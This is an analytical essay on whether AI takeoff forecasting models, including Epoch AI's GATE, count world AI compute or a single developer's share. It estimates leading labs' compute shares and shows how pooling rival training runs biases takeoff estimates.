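# Whose compute do AI takeoff models count? World totals, one developer's share, and the length of takeoff

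## Whose compute can a takeoff model be counting?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, for instance from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a more capable successor. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a faster takeoff leaves people less time to respond to clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. AI progress also has less time to spread around the world, which makes it more likely that one actor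 ends up far ahead.

Forecasters use models to estimate the length of takeoff. One of the main inputs is compute, the processing power of the chips on which AI systems learn and run. A modeller can count all the AI chips in the world or only the chips that one company uses, and modellers do not always say which they mean.

### Four bodies of work and their questions

The oldest of four prominent efforts is Davidson's compute-centric framework, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and presented in draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asks how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary adjustments profitably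 and within a year. Cognitive tasks include everything the human brain does at work, so a plumber's work counts when he diagnoses a leak but not when he turns the wrench. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI and its hardware, published the second, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. According to the accompanying post of 21 March, the modellers wanted to know whether AI will substantially speed up economic growth, how much investment it will attract and when, and how fast automation will change labour markets.

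AI 2027 is a scenario of AI development that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, with several supporting forecasts. One of these, the takeoff forecast, estimates how quickly AI would advance once it could take over the coding in AI research. In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier models with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which estimates when coding would be fully automated and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

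The fourth body of work comes from Forethought, a research organisation for which Davidson also writes. Its papers concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI algorithms while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden put the question in the title of their 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

These questions have different start and end points, so one group's "takeoff" may cover only part of another's. They also concern different kinds of takeoff. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI itself improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). Regulation or slow adoption could slow impact takeoff without affecting capabilities takeoff. GATE is largely about economic effects, and the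 other three are mostly about capabilities.

### Compute, effective compute and AI labour

Chips differ greatly in power, so counting them would be a misleading measure of compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the AI 2027 supplements, converts processing performance into units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A million H100-equivalents (H100e) is any mix of chips that together match the performance of a million H100s. One H100 performs around 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or roughly 3 × 10²² a year, according to the figures in *GATE*. H100e measure a rate of work, but modellers usually give the size of a training run as total FLOP, which is the rate multiplied by the time the chips spend on the run.

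A developer divides its chips among several uses. Training a model takes a fixed amount of compute, and once training ends, the developer can copy the model as often as it likes. Running the model, called inference, uses compute every time. Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train or serve a finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs.

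Better algorithms let the same chips do more, and the models need some way to put this on the same scale as hardware. The usual device is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If better algorithms halve the number of operations a training run needs to reach the same performance, effective compute doubles even with no new chips. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The studies *GATE* draws on suggest that the compute needed for a given benchmark result has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is a convenient but crude measure. It combines every kind of algorithmic progress into one number and leaves out data, which could become a separate constraint.

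AI labour is research done by running copies of AI systems, and the number of copies depends on compute as much as on the quality of the AI. Davidson gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks but has automated almost nothing, because the world has only enough compute to run one copy. He also cites a standard, very uncertain estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If an AI researcher needed about that much compute, each H100 would run one, and the number of chips would equal the number of AI researchers they could run.

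AI labour and experiment compute together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which yields more capable AI and more copies of it, and therefore more AI labour. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

### One formula for every model

All these uses of compute fit one expression:

compute in a given use = W × s × a

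W is world AI compute, the processing power of all AI chips operating worldwide. The developer share s is the fraction of W that one AI developer uses. The allocation fraction a is the fraction of that developer's compute that goes to one use, such as training, experiments or running AI researchers.

Take a world with 20 million H100e, a developer that uses 10% of it, and a decision to spend 40% of that on training. The developer has 2 million H100e, and its training gets

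20 million × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.8 million H100e,

which is 4% of the world total. Over a year, at full speed, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. All the chips in the world would perform about 6 × 10²⁹, or 25 times as much. The first two inputs are round but not fanciful: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and OpenAI's share of operational compute at around 10% to 15%. The 40% is only for illustration.

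The share s covers the compute a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. Ownership would be a poor guide, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own enormous fleets that their AI laboratories share with other parts of the business. It is less clear how to count chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* observes that the developer may have no power to move those chips to research. Compute that a developer cannot redirect matters less for a takeoff model.

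### World total, one developer, or no stated owner

Some modellers use a world total without separating firms, so a becomes the fraction of the world's compute that goes to a given use. This is harmless for some purposes but misleading for others. Suppose ten identical developers each use 10% of the world's 20 million H100e and each put 40% of their share into training. Training then gets 8 million H100e in total, but no single developer can put more than 0.8 million into a training run. Treating the 8 million as the size of the largest run wrongly assumes that all ten developers pool their training compute.

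Others model a leading developer, either by multiplying W by an explicit s or by starting from the firm's own stock, which is 2 million H100e in the example.

In a third group of calculations, the author does not specify whose compute is counted. The author writes only of "compute" or "experiment compute" and gives a growth rate or ratio that could apply to a firm, an industry or the whole world. The omission may be harmless, since a constant share does not affect growth rates. A reader can sometimes infer the owner from the observed rate of progress to which the author calibrated the model. If that rate comes from one laboratory's chips and staff, the model's constants probably apply to a laboratory too.

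One common quantity blurs these distinctions. The largest training run is the single run that uses the most compute at a given time, and it belongs to one developer. Davidson nevertheless expresses it through the world total. In the Open Philanthropy report, spending on compute for the largest run equals global spending on compute multiplied by the fraction of global FLOP that goes to that run. This fraction already contains s × a, although s never appears. It also cannot be split back into its parts. A run that takes 4% of a world total of 20 million H100e is compatible with very different developers:

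| Developer share (s) | Fraction spent on the run (a) | Compute on the run | Developer's remaining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.8 million H100e | 0.2 million H100e |
| 10% | 40% | 0.8 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e |
| 40% | 10% | 0.8 million H100e | 7.2 million H100e |

The training run is the same in every row, but the compute the developer has left for experiments and AI labour differs by a factor of 36. The 4% gives only a lower limit on the developer's share, because a firm that puts 4% of the world's compute into one run must be using at least that much. Growth in the fraction is also ambiguous. The developer may have gained chips from other users, or it may have moved its own chips out of experiments and customer service, which slows other parts of its work.

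### Why the choice could matter

Algorithmic research can happen inside one firm. Davidson and colleagues' central example of the software feedback loop is a leading AI developer that fully automates its research and engineering. Such a firm would run its AI researchers and their experiments on the same stock of chips, which it owns or rents, and could keep the results to itself. Its rivals' chips would not help it, so in this case a world total overstates both the AI labour and the experiment compute available to the firm.

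This argument is weaker if ideas spread between firms. Epoch AI's model allows for innovations that also benefit competitors. If every improvement spread immediately, all developers would in effect be working on the same stock of algorithms, and their combined compute would be a better count than any one firm's. That total would still be less than W, because many AI chips do work other than AI research, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds. Ten firms with a tenth of the chips each would also probably achieve less than one firm with all of them, because they would repeat many of one another's experiments.

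For the hardware and investment parts of the loop, by contrast, the world total is the natural quantity. Improving chips involves researchers at Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Building more chips involves mines, factories and power supplies in many countries. An AI developer may own none of this, and the better chips go to whoever buys them. Money also comes from outside the firm. AI that does useful work across the economy raises output and attracts investment, some of which pays for more chips.

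A single model may need to count both the world's compute and one developer's. For example, Davidson's milestone for AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks requires enough running copies to replace every human worker at those tasks, and those copies could run on anybody's chips. But the AI must first be trained, and a single developer owns the training run.

Which count matters also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, replacing the existing stock with chips of a new design takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. So in a takeoff lasting a few months, W could hardly grow faster than it already was. A developer that wanted much more compute for research would have to raise a, at the expense of its other work, or raise s by taking over chips that others use. How far it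 could raise s depends on how large its share was at the start.

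## How much of the world's AI compute does one developer use?

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had been using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, which comes to about 1.7 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five best-resourced developers, which also include xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, people running models that anyone can download, and AI for uses such as video, biology, robotics and social media feeds.

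In September 2026 Epoch AI published more detailed estimates, still for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million |

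According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the intervals come from simulations that combine many uncertain inputs, some of which are partly guesswork. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's figure is the best documented, because OpenAI is the only one of these developers that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and has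 the computing power of 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt therefore supports about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.2 million H100e if they are GB200s. OpenAI had both, and its fleet averaged roughly 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt.

The power-based estimate of 1.74 million H100e depends on what OpenAI's gigawatts include, which is uncertain. If they include cooling and everything else in the building, less power reaches the chips, and the estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance. OpenAI's spending supports the higher estimate. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and dividing its estimated rate of spending at the end of the year by the hourly price of a chip gives 1.64 million H100e.

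The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a rival's estimate. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes a memo in which OpenAI, arguing that it was well ahead, told investors that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. The total is at least plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that a single Indiana campus, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic disclosed its spending on compute in its filing for a stock-market listing but gave no gigawatt figures.

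The estimates also treat the two companies differently when a cloud provider sells access to their models. Anthropic pays for that compute, so Epoch AI includes it, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI models, and its total excludes them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e. The lower figure is better for a takeoff model because OpenAI probably could not redirect Microsoft's chips.

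### Which world total to divide by

The world total of about 20 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which counts chips sold and ready for installation, whether or not they are running in a data centre. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes the total slightly too high, and it omits smaller chipmakers, which makes the total slightly too low.

The delay between sale and use matters more. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. A chipmaker may also record a sale before the cloud company has received the hardware. If the typical delay is one quarter, the operating stock at the end of 2025 equals what chipmakers had sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, the stock is about 12 million.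 The totals differ so much because sales were growing fast, with about two-fifths of the 20 million coming from the last six months of 2025.

Dividing the September medians by each total gives these shares:

| Lag | World AI compute (W) | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 11% | 18% | 38% |
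| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 15% | 24% | 51% |

The bottom row is probably too high, because a longer lag lowers the developers' compute as well as the world's. OpenAI would have had fewer of the newest chips running, and so would have got less compute from the same 1.9 GW. According to Epoch AI, compute per gigawatt could be 0.83 to 1.16 times its central value, depending on the lag. At 0.83 times the central value, and with a world total of 12 million, OpenAI's share would be about 12%. The estimates for Google and Meta start from the chips they had bought, so a longer lag would lower those estimates too.

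### Why Google and Meta are hard to place

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but much of it did not go to leading AI models. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, whose customers include firms renting chips and businesses using Google's Gemini models. The other half served Google DeepMind's research and consumer products, as well as advertising, maps, translation and other services. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, with a plausible range from a third to two-thirds. Meta's split is hard to estimate because the company also runs recommender systems, the large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates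 that Meta's AI laboratory used about half of the company's operating chips, based on evidence that includes offhand remarks on a podcast.

Google could also give DeepMind more of its existing chips. All of Google's operating chips came to about 21% of a world total of 16 million H100e, roughly double DeepMind's share. In principle Google could give DeepMind all of them without buying any more, but it would have to break contracts with cloud customers and leave its advertising business short of compute. OpenAI has no such reserve and would have to rent more chips from others.

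### How fast the shares are growing

OpenAI's compute rose from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a factor of 17 in two years, or about 4 a year. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If a firm's compute grows fourfold while the world's grows threefold, its share rises by a third:

growth in s = 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33 a year.

The gap between the two growth rates is uncertain. The method based on cloud spending gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the method based on power. By that method, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2 times during 2025, barely faster than the rest of the world's. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while inferring the year-end rate of spending from the annual total requires further assumptions. That preference seems right,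 but the trend still rests on only two years of data from one company.

Evidence from 2026 mostly points to further gains. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's 2026 compute budget is $50 billion, about triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic's spending is growing faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year and Anthropic's third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, because newer chips do more per dollar while rental prices have risen by around 30% this year.

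A single contract can also sharply raise a developer's share. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI had been using. The data centre had roughly 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to pull much further ahead. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026), he forecast that each would pass 5 GW by the end of the year and that together they would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026. If the world's stock triples again this year, two-thirds of it will be new by December. With 30% of the new chips and 18% of the old ones, the two companies would have about 26% of the total. That is close to the 24% they would have if their compute quadrupled each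 year while the world's tripled. The two estimates diverge later, because Patel expects the companies to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028.

### Where growth in a share has to stop

Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration of how long such growth could last. Two firms start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and a little over 80% after five. These rates could not hold for a sixth year, because the firms' share would pass 100%.

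From then on, the firms' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically. Otherwise growth would slow but not stop, because even constant spending adds chips.

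The firms may slow down well before they reach the ceiling. Cloud companies have committed much of the world's compute to other customers under long contracts, and the remaining chips will cost more as the leaders bid for them. Compute now costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, according to Patel, and almost anyone can earn that back by serving a freely available model. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to buy 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it might afford this, but Patel warns that regulation could keep the companies' best models off the market and reduce that revenue.

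The ceiling on one firm's share matters less for a short takeoff than for a long one. A firm that starts with 11% of the world's compute and raises its share by a third each year has about 20% after two years, half after a little more than five, and all of it before the end of the eighth. A modeller can therefore extrapolate OpenAI's past growth through a takeoff of a year or two, but over a decade the same extrapolation would give one firm more chips than exist. The AI 2027 scenario does something similar to the short extrapolation when it gives its leading company a rising share.

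### What value of s a modeller could use now

No one has published a measured share for late 2026, so any current figure is an extrapolation. OpenAI had 9% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on the installation lag. At the end of 2026 it will have 12% to 19% if its share has since grown by a third a year, or still 9% to 15% if its compute has grown only as fast as the world's.

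Power forecasts imply a similar share. Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If all the new capacity runs chips as efficient as the GB200, OpenAI would have about 5.5 million to 6.7 million H100e. If the world's operating stock triples from 16 million H100e to about 48 million, OpenAI's share would be 11% to 14%.

For a takeoff led by one developer and starting now, values of s from about 10% to 20% are defensible, and about 13% is a reasonable central value. A value of 5% would suit a smaller leading developer such as SpaceXAI. Using a value much above 20% requires a specific reason, such as Google diverting its cloud and advertising chips to DeepMind, several developers pooling their compute, or a later starting date. If OpenAI and Anthropic do hold just over half of the world's compute by the end of 2028, split about equally, a takeoff beginning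 then could start with s at 25% to 30%.

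## Whose compute does Epoch's GATE model count?

GATE counts all the compute in the world used to train or run AI, and doesn't model individual AI developers. Epoch AI built it to study growth and investment across the world economy, and for those questions every chip that runs AI matters, whoever uses it. A world total is harder to defend for training, because GATE adds together every developer's training compute and treats the sum as one training run.

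### How investment becomes compute

The model has three modules, which form a loop. The compute module turns investment into chips and into research that improves chips and algorithms. The automation module splits the resulting effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which runs AI workers on those tasks. In the production module, AI and human workers use ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce the world's output. Part of that output pays for more chips and research.

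Physical compute, Q, is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year. In *GATE* it follows the equation

change in Q per year = I × H − δ × Q.

I is spending on chips, excluding the extra cost of expanding quickly. H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips provides, and it starts at 10¹⁸. The last term removes chips that fail or become obsolete. Its default rate, δ, is 30% per year, which Epoch AI took from the failure rate of processors in an American supercomputer.

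Expanding quickly is very expensive. If u is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the normal price of new compute by

((1 + 2u)⁴ − 1) / 8u.

Adding half the existing stock in a year makes new compute 3.75 times as expensive as normal, and adding as much as the whole stock makes it ten times as expensive. At GATE's starting values, raising annual spending a hundredfold, from $200 billion to $20 trillion, would add only about four times as much compute. Epoch AI justifies these costs by the difficulty of expanding the chip industry, where a new factory takes roughly two years to build and bring into production. The constraint applies to the world as a whole, but a single developer can avoid part of it by renting existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

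Software efficiency, S, starts at 1 and multiplies the value of every chip, old or new. It grows according to

growth rate of S = θ × R^0.14 × S^(−φ) × (1 − log S / log S_max).

R is annual spending on software research, which starts at $5 billion, and the constant θ is set so that the initial growth rate is 70% a year. Because the exponent on R is 0.14, doubling R raises the growth rate by only about 10%. The term with φ makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. The last factor slows growth as S approaches its ceiling, S_max, which is 10,000 by default.

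Epoch AI has published two incompatible values of φ. Its documentation gives the ratio 0.14/φ as 1.25, so φ is about 0.11, but the technical paper lists φ as 0.32, which makes the ratio 0.44. According to Epoch AI, growth accelerates if the ratio stays above 1, but progress slows when the ratio is below 1, even if investment keeps rising. Once software has become 100 times as efficient, it improves 2.6 times more slowly with the paper's value of φ than with the documentation's.

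Neither version includes compute for experiments. In both, the input to research is money, and chips either train AI or run it. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review written for Epoch AI after about three hours with the model, Greenblatt objects to this omission because he thinks research uses more compute than either training or useful inference. He also argues that the model in effect ignores AI that does research faster or better than people. The first objection matters for whose compute to count, since a developer's experiments are among the main reasons to count its compute separately.

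### One planner and no firms

A single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, runs GATE's world economy. Each year it divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It also splits compute between training and inference. It aims to maximise the lifetime well-being of a representative household, an imaginary one that stands for everyone. By default the planner knows from the start how much compute each level of automation will take.

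The planner's choices must satisfy

training compute + inference compute on all tasks ≤ Q × S,

where the right-hand side is the whole world's effective compute. (A further adjustment limits Q when computing produces too much heat, but it hardly matters until the stock is vastly larger.) GATE follows the world's labour force, capital, chips, hardware efficiency and software efficiency from year to year, along with its total effective compute and its largest training run. It doesn't divide any of these among firms. *GATE* acknowledges that the model therefore cannot represent competition between AI laboratories, or a firm's decision to hold back a model. It contains no prices, wages or interest rates either.

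An economic model can leave out firms without distorting its results. The economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI points out that a planner would make the same choices as a market if markets were sufficiently complete and research had no side effects on others. Roughly, complete markets would let people trade and insure everything that matters to them. Under these conditions, rival firms would allocate chips as the planner does, and a modeller who wanted only world totals could ignore them. The equivalence is least convincing for training, where several firms may each pay to produce much the same thing.

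### A training run that never ends

The level of automation depends on a quantity that *GATE* calls the size of the largest training run, C_T. Its equation is

change in C_T per year = D,

where D is all the effective compute that the planner puts into training that year. C_T is therefore a cumulative sum. It begins with one real training run and then adds all the world's training compute from the start of 2025 onwards. No run ever finishes, and no developer starts again from scratch.

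Epoch AI concedes that the single continuous run is "clearly false" as a description of AI training, but argues that it makes little difference to the results. Training compute grows so fast that the most recent additions make up most of the total. If it grew only fourfold a year, the latest year would still account for three-quarters of the total. This is a good reason not to worry about adding up compute across years, but it doesn't justify adding it up across firms. Epoch AI justifies that by pointing out that a few runs at large laboratories already use most of the world's training compute.

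GATE next accounts for AI models' ability to solve harder problems when they run for longer. By default, up to 100,000 times more inference can substitute for about 300 times more training, so GATE multiplies C_T by about 300 before working out which tasks AI can do. About 10% of tasks start out automated. This share begins to rise when the adjusted total reaches roughly 10^30.6 effective FLOP, then grows by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase until all tasks are automated at 10^36.5. The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which draw on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. It is highly uncertain, and Epoch AI allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41.

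A developer share would have a clear meaning in this part of the model. If a developer spends a fraction a of its compute on training, its run would grow by s × a × Q × S each year, whereas GATE adds together the training compute of every developer. This also affects policy experiments, such as the cap on large training runs that *GATE* suggests users could apply to imitate regulation. A real cap on the size of a run would let ten developers each train up to the limit, but the same cap in GATE would stop training worldwide once the cumulative total reached it.

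### Starting values from different owners

GATE's equations contain no firms, but some of its starting values come from firms:

| Quantity at the start of 2025 | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for running AI | 10²⁸ FLOP a year | The world's AI chips, reduced at least tenfold |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | One Google model, Gemini Ultra |
| Spending on compute | $200 billion a year | Major AI firms combined |
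| Spending on software research | $5 billion a year | An assumed 50,000 AI researchers at $100,000 each |
| Spending on hardware research | $100 billion a year | An assumed 100 or so hardware companies |

The training run therefore starts as Google's but grows with everyone's compute as soon as the simulation begins. If the planner used a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP for training in the first year, it would add 20 times the compute of Gemini Ultra. A developer with 13% of the total that used the same fraction for training would add less than three times the compute of Gemini Ultra.

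But the starting stock of compute is surprisingly small. Epoch AI began with estimates of 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year for all the world's AI hardware, then lowered them to 10²⁸ because much of that hardware would not be available. That equals only about 330,000 H100e. OpenAI alone had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's later estimate, and the world probably had six or seven million. Some of the reduction may allow for chips that run below their rated speed, but that could hardly explain a factor of 20.

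So GATE's world starts with about as much compute as one leading developer really had. This partly offsets the exaggeration that comes from pooling everyone's training. But multiplying GATE's starting stock by a developer's share gives too low a figure. 13% of 330,000 H100e is 43,000, less than half of what OpenAI had a year earlier. A modeller would have to raise the world total to a realistic level before applying the share.

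### What the model predicts

Epoch AI's headline results describe the world economy:

- Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when *GATE* appeared.
- Economic growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%.
- Even with conservative settings, such as modest returns to hardware and software research, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

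Growth increases over about a decade. All these results depend on the assumption that AI can eventually do every task, given enough compute. Epoch AI did not publish a single headline figure for the time from partial to full automation, so getting one requires running the model with stated settings.

The default run is much more extreme than the cautious wording about two decades implies. The planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027, according to the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, who put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasoned that output would have to rise at that rate on average across every sector, including work such as mining by hand that AI barely affects. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres is almost 1% of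 world output, far below the 20% that GATE's planner spends from the start.

Part of the gap comes from having one planner who knows the future. Real investors do not know whether AI will ever do every task, and they cannot coordinate a fifth of the world's output. In one optional setting, the planner starts out unsure how far automation can go, so it invests less and growth is slower. Another option makes research spending less effective, to imitate firms that invest too little because competitors share the benefits.

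Greenblatt, by contrast, found even the preset for the 95th percentile much less aggressive than his own median expectation of takeoff. He and the two economists were judging different things, since GATE can produce an economic boom that seems far too early to an economist and still leave out the research feedback that an AI forecaster considers central.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Epoch AI says they depend on the model's settings and are not its own forecasts, and it considers the model more useful for showing the general pattern of automation. It also warns that the solver can produce errors. About a year later, Epoch AI wrote in *How close is AI to taking my job* that GATE has over forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method. The assumptions about how much compute it takes to automate a given number of tasks are among those that matter most to the results, and Benzell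 and Fradkin found that part of the model poorly justified.

### Why inference calls for a world total

In GATE, output depends on how many AI workers the economy can run, and those workers can run on anyone's chips. GATE divides the compute assigned to a task by the compute one worker needs to get the number of AI workers on that task. A worker needs 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest, which takes about 33 H100e with early-2025 software. The world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have run 600,000 workers on the hardest tasks, if anyone had trained an AI able to do them. OpenAI's chips could have run about 52,000, so counting only OpenAI's compute would leave out more than nine-tenths of the potential AI workforce.

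The rest of the production module is global too. It combines AI labour with 3.6 billion human workers and the world's capital, and it treats different tasks as complements, so scarce labour on one task limits the value of the others. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks in an economy that had previously relied on people. With GATE's default settings, the economy's effective labour would rise 2.9-fold if nobody changed jobs and 5.8-fold if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Both AI's ability to supply that labour and the effect on investment would depend on the chips available to the whole economy.

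This argument also depends on GATE's assumption that every automated task uses the best available model. A single developer may own that model, so its capabilities reach the rest of the world's chips only if the developer sells access widely, licenses the model or releases it. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, other firms' chips run weaker models, which still contribute to output but cannot perform the most recently automated tasks. In that case, a world total is still the right starting point for inference, but it overstates what other firms' chips can do.

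### Why rival training runs do not add up

Developers can copy a trained model, so a planner needs to develop each capability only once. Competing firms develop the same capability separately, and the best of their models may be little better than the rest, but GATE treats all their training runs as one run of the combined size.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give a rough idea of the error. The five developers with the most compute together used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone, so if all five devoted the same fraction to training, adding their runs together would overstate OpenAI's by a factor of 3.5. On the steep part of GATE's automation curve, that overstatement is equivalent to about 8% of all tasks. If everyone else who uses AI chips also devoted that fraction to training, and OpenAI had 13% of the world total, the factor would be 7.7, equivalent to about 13% of tasks. The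 error is therefore smaller when only a few developers train models, but it is still there.

These errors are small beside the range of eight orders of magnitude that Epoch AI allows for the compute needed to automate everything. They could still matter because they all bias GATE in the same direction. Treating duplicated training as one run can only make its takeoff too fast, whereas an error in the compute requirement could make it too fast or too slow.

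Some of the rival firms' work would not be wasted. One developer might train a model that excels at law and another a model that excels at biology, and together they could automate more tasks than either could alone. GATE cannot represent this because it ranks all tasks by difficulty and has every model become able to do them in the same order. Ideas also spread between rivals, which supports GATE's use of a single level of software efficiency for the whole world, at least as an approximation.

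Competition could also increase the amount of training. The reviewer for Epoch AI notes that firms may invest more than a planner would, in pursuit of monopoly profits, when the winner stands to take most of the market. But for OpenAI's run to match the planner's in the five-firm example, competition would have to raise total training compute 3.5-fold. The option that weakens research spending does not help here, because it does not apply to training compute.

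A user can still approximate duplicated training without rewriting the model. Automation depends only on the size of the training run relative to the compute each task needs, so giving the leading developer 1/3.5 of the world's training compute is nearly the same as making every task need 3.5 times as much. The match is not exact because the initial run already belongs to one developer. The compute needed for full automation would rise from 10^36.5 to about 10^37 effective FLOP, and the compute at which automation starts to rise would increase by the same factor. Inference would stay at the world total, so the model would still count every AI worker in the economy.

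## Whose compute stands behind AI 2027's one-year takeoff?

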